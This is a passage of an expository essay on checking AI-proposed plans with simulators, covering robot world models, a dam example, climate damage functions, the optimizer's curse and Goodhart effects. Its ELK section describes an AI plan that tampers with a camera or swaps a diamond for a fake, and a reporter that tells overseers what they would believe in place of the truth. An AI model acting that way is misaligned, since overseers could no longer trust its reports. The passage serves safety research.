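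The test also has to measure something that affects the decision. *GigaWorld-1* compared automatic video scores with human judgments of whether a simulated episode matched the real one. Two scores that reward stable appearance correlated negatively with the human judgments (−0.45 and −0.42), because a video in which nothing moves does well on both. Average daily error has a similar flaw for the dam, because 20 badly wrong days in 40 years would hardly change it.

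### Ranking plans and getting their scores right

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tests whether simulated scores match real ones. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, to generate the images that should follow from the current views of a robot's four cameras and a series of planned poses. They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. Each version faced 80 combinations of scene and instruction, once in the video model and once in reality. People watched the eight-second episodes and marked each as a success or a failure.

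The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best version, the model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, though the predictions were again too low. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those in the changed scenes.

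A correct ranking is enough to choose the best of several plans, but not to tell whether a plan meets a threshold. Suppose a reservoir model underestimates every flood risk by half. It still ranks all schedules correctly, but a schedule whose real risk of 1 in 600 is over the limit could pass because its simulated risk is only 1 in 1,200.

The error varies between models, so the operator can't apply the same correction to all of them. In a small test with three policies in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks too easy. The error can also depend on how good the plan is. *PrimeSim* (2026) used a conventional simulator as the reference and found that one video model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with an average error of about 8. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which also used a simulator as the reference, baseline models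 overrated bad policies. They predicted success after failed grasps, and the line fitted to their predictions gives a policy that never succeeds a score of about 9%. Overrating bad policies is the more worrying error for a safety check, because its main job is to recognize bad plans.

Reported correlations also vary widely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models against a simulator. The best reached only 0.597, although rerunning the simulator gave 0.942. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. *RoboWorld* compared overall scores, and its correlation rose with the number of trials, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task and averaged the results. Overall scores average over many tasks, which cancels errors that would remain in a single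 task. Checking one plan is closer to the harder, per-task test, so a leaderboard correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that a model can judge a single plan.

### Replaying simulated plans for real

*From Word to World* tests language models as simulators in five text environments: household chores, science experiments, a text adventure, an online shop and calls to software tools. Li and colleagues trained two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each environment. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, then predicted the next situation exactly in 99.9% of cases for chores, 98.6% for experiments, 70.6% for the adventure, 79.1% for the shop and 48.9% for tool calls. The adventure figure is a lower bound, because the same situation can be described in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples instead of this training, scored 77% for chores.

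To test whole plans, Li and colleagues let an agent finish a task inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, this ratio was 0.96 for chores, 0.91 for experiments, 0.92 for the adventure and 0.67 for the shop, where search results were too varied to predict. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

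The share of simulated successes that fail in reality is a more relevant number for a simulated check. In the adventure, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated run, but only 69% of the replays worked, so 31% of the passes were false. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had no false passes. All three models used the same simulator, so the difference came from their plans. Li and colleagues had trained the simulator on episodes by GPT-4o, and they think that weaker agents took actions that were rare in those episodes. In a smaller experiment with science tasks, training on episodes by four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

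Checking a new AI with an old model is therefore risky, because the AI may plan better than its predecessors and still do things that the model's data do not cover. But an imperfect simulator can be useful. In the shop, agents could simulate the final purchase and continue shopping if the model predicted a failure. With up to two such checks per task, all seven agents improved, by 1 to 16 percentage points.

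### Changing the action on purpose

Testing a model on data withheld from training shows how well it predicts the results of what people or machines usually did. Vetting involves a plan that nobody has carried out, so the model has to be right about what the actions cause. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that learns that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know how a particular car's safety changes when visibility gets worse.

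This confusion could be dangerous at the dam. Operators have always released the most water during storms, when the lake was rising anyway, so a model trained on their records might predict that opening the gates raises the lake. It could still make accurate predictions for months hidden from it during training, because the same operators ran the dam then. The operator can expose the error by opening the gates wider than usual on a dry day and comparing the result with the prediction.

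*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of robot world models by taking actions that should succeed and altering them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. The models showed a failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases, depending on the configuration. Yang and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Further training on one robot's successes raised a model's completion rate for normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but the share of altered actions it showed failing fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A test of normal tasks alone would have shown a great improvement and missed this decline. AI judges did the scoring and agreed with people more than 85% of the time, so small differences mean little, but this decline is large.

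Zhang and colleagues instead changed the scene, looking for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Over 60 such pairs, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change, which matters because a safety check depends on finding such differences. The test included only pairs with a large real difference, so it could not show how often the models predict a large difference where there is none.

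Simulated tests can still find real dangers. The Google DeepMind team used the video model to simulate a policy responding to "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and the gripper touched the hand. It did so again when they repeated the scene with real props. A danger that appears in simulation is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of safety, because many models show plans succeeding that would fail in reality.

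### Why passing tests does not verify a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. At the time, US agencies wanted validated models to help show that a nuclear waste repository would be safe. One group had defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy to demonstrate compliance, which presupposes the result.

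They argue that proof is possible only in a closed system, where every part is known to be correct. The earlier proof that the lake cannot overflow if inflow stays below 4 million cubic metres a day applies to such a system. Real rivers are open systems, with soil that nobody has fully measured and processes that no equation includes. Matching the data does not prove a model correct either, because different models can fit the same data.

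For example, suppose that no storm in the dam's records brought more than 100 mm of rain. In one model, 40% of the rain always runs into the lake. In another, 40% of the first 100 mm runs into the lake, but then the soil is full and all further rain runs off. Both models fit the records equally well, but in a 200 mm storm the first predicts 80 mm of runoff and the second predicts 140 mm. The records can't be used to choose between them, but knowledge of soil favors the second.

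Oreskes and colleagues also criticize a common way of using hidden data, in which modellers tune a model on half of the records and "verify" it on the other half. The match is typically poor, so they adjust the model until it fits. The second half has then become tuning data, and the model has not been tested. A model can still be confirmed to a degree, which grows with the number and variety of its correct predictions. Oreskes and colleagues expect the same of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

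*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) describes a literature in which some authors call validation essential and others call it impossible. Taken literally, the impossibility argument is too broad, because it applies equally to the claim that a bridge will hold. People can make sound decisions without a true model. The points about rival models and used-up data are more useful, because a checker can look for both.

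### A credibility procedure for the dam

Engineers have procedures for the narrower question of whether a model is good enough for a given purpose. One is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices. The FDA's guidance on simulation is consistent with it. In V&V 40, verification means only checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing the model with the real world. Slides from CompBioMed, a European centre for computational biomedicine, list the steps in order, from posing the question to deciding whether the model is credible.

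The question for the dam is whether to operate its gates on the AI's schedule for the next 30 days. The next step is to define the context of use, which is the model's exact role alongside other evidence. The model estimates the flood risk for a lake that starts with 55 to 65 million cubic metres of water, and the decision depends mainly on that estimate.

The operator then assesses the model risk, which combines how much the decision relies on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high, so the tests have to be strict. If the model were only used to choose between schedules that engineers had already approved, weaker tests would be enough.

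The operator has to set accuracy targets before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. Suppose they require the predicted storage on day 30 to be within 3 million cubic metres of the real figure in 95% of test months, and the predicted peak river level in town to be within 20 cm of the real one in every recorded flood. They plan to hide one whole year of data from the model at a time, because neighbouring days are too alike for a fair test, and to add some trial releases in dry weather. The software also has to pass a check that simulated water never appears from nowhere.

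Suppose the 40 years of records contain four floods. The model's predictions of storage and three of the flood peaks meet their goals, but it underestimates the fourth peak by 60 cm because rain fell on snow and the model leaves out snowmelt. The modeller can add snowmelt and get all four right, but will then have used the fourth flood to tune the model, and the records contain no other snow flood to test the new version on.

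Even predicting all four floods would have been modest evidence, since a model that misses half of all floods has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. The records also cannot directly confirm that the risk is within the limit. Even 40 years without a flood would show with 99% confidence only that the monthly risk was below about 1%, ten times the limit. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take more than 380 years without a flood, with the river, the town and the way the dam is run unchanged throughout.

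The model therefore fails for the operator's intended use. It is credible for predicting storage, and perhaps for comparing schedules when there is no snow above the lake. The operator could narrow the context of use to those tasks and keep the manual rule for everything else. To use the model for the 1 in 1,000 limit, the operator would need flood evidence from outside the dam's own records.

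## Putting a value on simulated outcomes

Even with a perfect forecast of the river, the operator would have to decide how bad each outcome is. The flood rule ignores how deep the water gets, so an obvious improvement is to give each flood a penalty that depends on its depth and compare schedules by expected penalty.

Suppose one schedule has a 1 in 1,500 chance of putting 30 cm of water in the town, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting 2 metres there. If a flood does $50 million of damage per metre of depth, both schedules have an expected cost of $10,000. But deep water can sweep houses away. If a 2-metre flood does $1 billion of damage, the schedule that risks it has an expected cost of $100,000, even though the forecast is the same. People in a town that has never had more than 50 cm of water can't tell from its records which damage formula is right.

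Climate economists have this problem on a far larger scale. Much of their disagreement about how far to cut emissions comes from differing views on the shape of the damage function, the formula for the economic output lost to warming.

### The formula in DICE

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives the damage function from the 2008 version of William Nordhaus's model DICE:

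$M(T) = \frac{aT^2}{1+aT^2}, \quad a = 0.002388$

where $M$ is the share of world output lost when the world is $T$ degrees Celsius warmer. At 2°C, $aT^2$ is about 0.0096, so the loss is about 1%. Because of the square, damage at first roughly quadruples when warming doubles, and the denominator keeps the loss below 100%. The formula gives a loss of about 8% at 6°C and 19% at 10°C.

Weitzman found the higher figures unconvincing. The last time the world was about 10°C warmer than it is now was more than 30 million years ago, when palm trees and alligators lived near the North Pole. Yet if the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries and then loses 19%, it ends up 44 times its present size instead of 55 times. Growth of 1.9% a year with no climate damage would have the same result.

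Weitzman adds, in fairness to Nordhaus, that the formula was meant only for small amounts of warming. But it still produces an estimate of the loss at 10°C, and a program that searches for the best policy will use that estimate whether or not it is reliable.

### Two formulas that agree on mild warming

In a later paper, Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, adds one term to the denominator. The share of consumption that remains is then

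$C(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{T}{20.46}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{T}{6.081}\right)^{6.754}}$

Without the last term, this is the DICE formula, since $1/20.46^2$ is about 0.00239. The last term is only about 0.0005 at 2°C, but at 6°C it is 0.91 and dominates the sum. The table below also includes a cubic version, which replaces $T^2$ with $T^3$ and gives the same loss at 2°C.

| Warming | Loss with DICE's square | Loss with a cube | Loss with Weitzman's extra term |
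|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 21% | 50% |
| 10°C | 19% | 54% | 97% |

Data from the mild range cannot show which column is right. At 1.5°C, DICE's formula and Weitzman's differ by about 0.008% of output, or about $8 billion a year in a $100 trillion world economy. Nobody can measure climate's effect on output that precisely. More years of data at the same temperatures would hardly help, because the disagreement is about temperatures that no modern economy has experienced.

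Weitzman chose the extra term so that people would lose half of their consumption at 6°C and 99% at 12°C, and he admits that "all damage functions are made up". The choice of 12°C has some physical basis. At about that point, according to a study he cites, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat and humidity would kill a person within about six hours. Knowledge from outside economics can therefore rule out some curves, just as knowledge of soil helped to choose between the two runoff models, but it still leaves a wide range of them.

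The choice of formula can change the verdict on a plan. The policy recommended in some models let greenhouse gases rise to the equivalent of about 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, for which Weitzman's middle estimate of eventual warming is 4.3°C. If the same temperature probabilities are used with both formulas, the chance of losing at least half of consumption is about 0.1% under the DICE formula and about 19% under the alternative. Under a rule that allowed up to a 1% chance of such a loss, the plan would pass with the DICE formula and fail with the alternative.

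Both formulas also share the assumption that warming takes away a percentage of consumption, so a rich enough world can make up for any amount of warming. Weitzman leans towards subtracting the harm directly from people's well-being, which makes extra consumption a much poorer substitute for a stable climate.

Someone checking a plan doesn't always have to choose between formulas, because they can score it with each one and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, it helps to work out the break-even point. In the example of the two floods, the operator should prefer to risk the shallow one if a 2-metre flood would cost more than $100 million. Engineers can probably judge whether it would, even if they can't draw the whole curve.

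### Are damage functions more than guesses?

Robert Pindyck, the economist who called these models nearly useless, thinks the damage function is one of their worst parts. Pindyck (2015) writes in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that there is "no theory and no data" to draw on. Modellers can at least argue from physics when they estimate the temperature that follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide. When they estimate the damage, they pick a formula and its parameters with no basis for choosing, for example, a square over a cube. Pindyck adds that putting probabilities on the parameters doesn't help if the formula itself is arbitrary.

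Economists have many studies of how weather affects output, especially in farming. Pindyck objects to using them because they cover short periods and small changes, whereas a damage function has to describe what happens over 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5°C. The studies could overstate the damage, since a farmer who loses a crop in one hot summer may plant something else if every summer is hot. They could also understate it, since a farmer who gets through one dry year on stored water can't do so for ten years in a row.

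Defenders of such formulas usually reply that all models simplify, and that people who reject a formula still have to judge the damage somehow, so their assumptions are better made in the open. Pindyck would rather rely on expert opinion, perhaps with a simple and transparent model. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a damage function for extreme warming is largely expert opinion written as an equation. The advantage of an equation is that anyone can work out what it implies at 6°C and object, as Weitzman did.

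Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models on similar grounds. They write that a model's purpose isn't to replicate the world exactly, and that a small model can show the trade-off between consumption now and later more clearly than a detailed one. That is a good reason to use DICE to understand the problem, but a weaker reason to rely on it to judge a particular plan.

*Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticizes an earlier defence of the curve's smoothness. According to the paper, the DICE manual justified leaving out sharp thresholds by citing a survey of tipping points, which are large changes in the climate system that become hard to stop once they start. Nordhaus read the survey as finding no critical tipping points with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reaches at least 3°C. Even if he read it correctly, the survey supports a smooth curve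 only up to 3°C.

### What changed in DICE-2023

The current version of DICE has a steeper curve, with a coefficient almost twice that of the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss at 3.1% of output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. The 3°C figure is the sum of 1.6% from a review of published studies, 1% for tipping points, and a 0.5% judgmental adjustment for what the studies leave out, such as extreme events, biodiversity loss and social unrest. Barrage and Nordhaus say the function is not well suited to warming above 4°C.

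The 1% loss for tipping points shows how a formula can give a larger loss at high temperatures than its source found. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* simulated eight tipping points and found a loss of about 1% at 3°C and 1.4% at 6°C, with some runs above 4%. DICE-2023 assumes that this loss also grows with the square of the temperature, so 1% at 3°C becomes 4% at 6°C. The study is some evidence against a curve as steep as Weitzman's, but only for the tipping points it included. It too needed a formula to turn physical changes into lost consumption.

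Barrage and Nordhaus also tried a function from another review of the literature, with a loss of 9% at 3°C. This raised the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, from the baseline $66 to $124. With the standard function, the best policy allows 2.6°C of warming by 2100, and limiting it to 2°C fails the cost-benefit test, but that limit passes with the alternative function.

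The verdict can change so easily because the plans score almost the same. With the standard damage function, the best policy makes the world $120 trillion better off than current policies, and the 2°C limit makes it $107 trillion better off. The difference is about 0.2% of total wealth in the model. Rejecting the 2°C limit over a gap that small would be a mistake when the damage function could be wrong by a factor of three. The finding that either policy is much better than current policies is far more secure.

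The discount rate, which sets how much later harm counts, can matter even more than the damage function. At 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 76 cents today, and at 1% it counts as $37. In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon is $32 a tonne at 5% and $485 at 1%. No forecast could show which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much people should care about later generations.

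### Newer estimates from data

Pindyck's claim that there are no data is less true than it was in 2015. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) replaced DICE's single curve with separate damage functions for four sectors, which raised the social cost of carbon from $59 to $80 a tonne with everything else held constant. As a check, the paper substituted two global curves from literature reviews, which changed its preferred estimate by no more than 18%. That is fairly good agreement, but all of these curves draw on much the same research.

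Other economists estimate damage from how past weather affected growth. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) put such estimates into DICE and found that the best policy kept warming close to 2°C, well below what the original DICE recommended. But the estimates were too uncertain to show whether warming does harm or good overall.

The estimated loss depends heavily on how long the effect of a hot year lasts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each hot year reduces output by 1% and 30 come in a row. If the economy recovers fully after each year, output in the final year is 1% lower. If it never recovers, the losses compound and output is 26% lower. A study of what happens within a single hot year can't distinguish these cases.

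Results also depend on which weather a study includes. Neal (2025) added global weather to models that had included only local weather, and the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions rose from about 11% to about 40%. The best amount of warming fell from about 2.7°C to 1.7°C. A likely reason is that a country with a failed harvest can import food if the rest of the world has had a normal year, but not if everyone's harvest fails. Most projections also add the same warming to every day of the year, although some seasons warm faster than others. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) allowed for this difference in data from 1,659 regions, which increased the estimated damage to growth around mid-century by about 16%.

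These studies give damage functions a better basis for mild warming than they had when Pindyck wrote, but they don't remove his objection for high temperatures. Adding one kind of variable can also nearly quadruple an estimate, so such estimates are not yet reliable enough to settle a close case.

### How one country changed the result

In 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a much higher estimate in *Nature*. They projected that climate change would make world output 19% lower by about 2050 than it would otherwise be, and about 62% lower by 2100 with high emissions. Institutions including the US government and the World Bank used the work for financial planning.

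Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* describes how three other researchers, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, tested the result by removing one country at a time. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100. Removing any other country made little difference. In the study's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000 and rose by over 90% in some regions in 2010, but World Bank figures put the country's growth between −0.2% and 7.7% a year over four decades.

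A small country can have so much influence because standard regression methods square the errors, so a swing of 90% counts as much as about 2,000 swings of 2%. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that reflect local prices. The figures for the following years came from another source, so the numbers jumped where the two series met.

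Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and also changed their method, adding a control for economic trends unrelated to climate. They then estimated the loss in 2050 at 17%. Hsiang objected to changing the method after the error came to light. The 6% and the 17% come from nearly the same data, so most of the gap comes from the choice of method, and correcting the data did not settle which method is right.

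The paper had also understated its uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that neighbouring regions are not independent pieces of evidence. If one economic crisis hits ten regions at once, their data are closer to one observation than to ten. A partial adjustment for this widened the likely range for 2050 from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the adjustment still ignored distant regions that belong to the same economic zone. On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the original paper because the changes were too large for a correction, and said they would submit a new version.

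The retraction doesn't show that climate damage is small. Even the 6% for 2050 is more than DICE-2023's 4.4% for 2100 under current policies, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The test that exposed the error was simple, and that is the more useful lesson for anyone running a simulated check. The dam's operator can run the same test by refitting the flood-cost formula, leaving out one recorded flood at a time. If leaving out one flood reverses the verdict, the formula does little more than describe that flood.

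The paper's figures can also mislead when used to judge a policy. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), annual damage in mid-century is about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original. Cutting emissions would prevent little of that damage, because losses under high and low emissions clearly differ only after mid-century. The ratio therefore doesn't compare the policy's cost with its benefit. A plan should get credit only for the harm it prevents, by the same logic as ARIA's rule that an AI is blamed only for the harm it adds.

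### What output does not measure

Lost output is an incomplete measure of the harm from warming. The University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker collected the judgments of more than 60 climate scientists for *Recalibrating climate risk* (February 2026). The report argues that economic models increasingly understate the risk as warming approaches 2°C, partly because most of them link damage to the average global temperature, while people suffer from local heatwaves, floods and droughts.

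Gross domestic product (GDP) undercounts deaths and illness. It measures what an economy produces, so a heatwave that kills a thousand retired people hardly affects it. GDP can even rise after a disaster, because rebuilding counts as production. If the operator scored schedules by the region's GDP, a flood that destroyed 200 houses might raise a schedule's score.

The report sensibly recommends that modellers give ranges rather than single best estimates and state where their models stop working. The judgments of climate scientists are good evidence that smooth curves leave out important physical effects. They don't measure economic damage, though, and are much weaker evidence about how large the loss would be.

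A total can also hide who bears the loss. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) notes that some local gains and losses are redistribution and can cancel out globally, for example when firms move away from a threatened coast. In the revised Potsdam figures, the population-weighted average of percentage losses fell only from 19% to 17%. The dollar loss fell by about a sixth, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion a year, because more of the damage now fell on poorer regions, where losing a given share of income costs fewer dollars. Similarly, if a dam is run to minimize property damage, the best plan will be to flood the cheapest houses.

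Economists can add deaths to the score by putting a money value on the risk of dying. Suppose a schedule carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood that kills 100 people, and the operator values each life at $10 million. The expected cost is $100,000, so the schedule passes if it saves $150,000 worth of irrigation water. Many residents would not accept that trade. For a safety check, it is usually better for the operator to set a separate limit on the risk to life, which no amount of water can offset.

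### When a plan deceives the camera

Adding deaths to the score corrects an omission that people already know about. A different problem arises when a plan breaks the connection between what is measured and what matters. The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on making AI systems safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault full of machinery, which an AI operates to protect a diamond.

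A learned model takes the camera's images and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters can judge only the result they see in the video. A plan gets a high rating if it keeps the thief out, but also if it lets the thief take the diamond and puts a fake in its place, or if it tampers with the camera.

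The forecast in this example is correct, because the camera will show a diamond. Comparing predicted images with real ones, as in the tests of robot simulators, would therefore not reveal the problem. Something similar could happen at the dam if the rule refers to the gauge in town. Suppose a sudden release on day 9 jams the gauge, which keeps reading 2.1 metres while the river rises into the streets. A model that has learned to predict the gauge would correctly predict 2.1 metres, and the schedule would pass.

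More sensors are an obvious remedy, because several cameras that watch each other are harder to fool than one. Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The model predicted the false image correctly, so its internal calculations must somehow have reflected the tampering. ARC's preferred approach is to extract this information, which would let people reject the plan without understanding how it works. ARC calls the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge.

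### Remedies and their counterexamples

The simplest attempt is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can't supply correct answers for plans they don't understand, so they train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard cases.

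The counterexample is a reporter that learns to give the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator and contrast it with the direct translator, an honest reporter that converts the model's own information into an answer. Suppose the model represents what is at every point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond, while the human simulator uses only the predicted video to work out what a viewer would conclude. In the easy cases the viewer is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favor the direct translator. If the people who label the data make even a few mistakes, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

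One way to separate the two is to collect harder training cases and have other AI systems help people understand what happened. But *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that training can produce kinds of understanding that people cannot reach through scientific inquiry with similar resources. Even with help, labellers would not understand some plans, and for those the human simulator can still answer wrongly without penalty in training.

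Another way is to put dishonest reporters at a disadvantage, for instance by favouring simple or fast ones. Imitating a person's whole line of reasoning seems wasteful when the answer is already in the model. This works only if translating that answer is easier than simulating a person. If the model represents the world in terms very unlike ours, the translation could be so long and complicated that simulating a person is easier.

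The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reward for reporters that respond to what is really happening. The reward uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the camera would, has to give the same answer to both, while a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, can tell them apart. But a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant difference between the situations, in which case its answers would vary without being true.

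These counterexamples don't show that the remedies would fail in practice. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it counted a method as a failure if anyone could describe a plausible model, however unlikely, for which it went wrong. Christiano and colleagues expect some of the simple approaches to be useful in real systems. Still, good answers on cases people understand don't guarantee good answers on the rest. That is a serious gap in a safety check, because the operator most needs the reporter for the cases people don't understand.

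The dam's operator can avoid much of this difficulty, because a hand-built model has separate variables for the river and the gauge. If the rule limits the river's simulated height, jamming the gauge won't help a schedule pass. The operator can also use conservation of water to check the real gauge. If the dam releases an extra 3 million cubic metres in a day and the reading in town doesn't change, the operator should send someone to look at the river.

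## What happens when an optimizer searches inside the model

Limiting the river's simulated height stops a schedule from passing by jamming the gauge, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong about the river. Every model is wrong about some schedules. This matters more when a program searches for the schedule with the best simulated result, because the program is more likely to choose a schedule if the model overestimates how well it will work. If an engineer wrote the schedule without consulting the model, there is no particular reason for the model's errors to favor it.

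### The optimizer's curse

The effect appears even when every estimate is right on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three plans that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the highest error because the plans are worth the same. On average, the chosen plan's estimate is 0.85 too high.

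The overestimate grows with the number of plans. Smith and Winkler went up to ten, and the same calculation gives the larger figures:

| Plans compared | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

If 1,000 plans are equally good and each estimate is unbiased, the one with the highest estimate looks about 3.2 better than it is.

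Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't depend on normal errors. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$

The first step holds because no plan is worth more than $b$, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than $w$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the choice of $b$ doesn't depend on them. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment with the winner, therefore can't be negative on average.

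Errors that all plans share don't help any of them win. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good plans. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winning plan is overestimated 75% of the time. If the errors always go the same way, the figure falls to 50% and the bias disappears. But a shared error can still let a whole batch of bad schedules past the dam's fixed threshold.

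The optimizer's curse is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others, because the plan with the highest estimate is then often the best one. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best plan is chosen 73% of the time, and the chosen plan's estimate is 0.54 too high on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 for this case. In a 2007 correction, they traced the mistake to their simulation. The original figures come from comparing the chosen plan's estimate with the true value of the best plan instead of the true value of the chosen plan.

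### How much of a good score is real

A search usually covers many plans of varying quality. Suppose that the plans' true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, and that the model's errors are independent of them and have standard deviation $\sigma_X$. Of the winner's lead over the average plan, the share that is real is then, on average,

$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$

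For a search over 1,000 plans with $\sigma_V = 1$, this gives:

| Size of the model's errors ($\sigma_X$) | Winner's score | Real part | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The search is worthwhile in every row, because even the worst model finds a plan well above average. The curse is therefore tolerable for someone who only wants a good plan, but not for someone who has to decide whether the plan meets a threshold, because the score is wrong and the worst model gives its winning plan the highest score. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, though Ben-Haim points out that somebody has to supply the probabilities for that.

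Some of the error in a simulated flood risk comes from running too few rollouts. Suppose an operator runs each schedule 10,000 times and passes any with fewer than 10 floods. An AI submits 20 schedules, each with a flood risk of 1 in 700 in the model, so all of them should fail. Each has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. The operator can expose this luck by rerunning any schedule that passes, using new random storms. But if the model contains a wrong equation, the new runs will reproduce the error.

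### When a few errors are enormous

A model with normally distributed errors overrates a plan by more than five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million plans. If very large errors are more common than that, a search can end up choosing plans that score well almost entirely because of the model's errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem about this. They were studying language models that people train with learned scores of human approval, but the mathematics applies to any score that is the sum of a true value $V$ and an independent error $X$. Suppose someone accepts only plans that score at least $t$. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare slowly, and extreme true values become rare sufficiently faster, then

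$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \ge t] = E[V]$

A very high score can come from an excellent plan or from a huge error in the score. When huge errors are far more common than excellent plans, almost every very high score comes from an error unrelated to the plan's quality. As the score required for acceptance rises, the accepted plans therefore become no better on average than plans picked at random. If the errors instead have light enough tails, and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the true value of the accepted plans grows without limit as the required score rises.

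Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. As before, the schedules' true values have a standard deviation of 1. One model's errors are normally distributed, also with a standard deviation of 1. The other model's chance of overrating a schedule by more than $x$ points is $1/(2x^3)$ for large $x$, so it overrates one schedule in 2,000 by more than 10 points and one in 2 million by more than 100. It underrates schedules by these amounts equally often.

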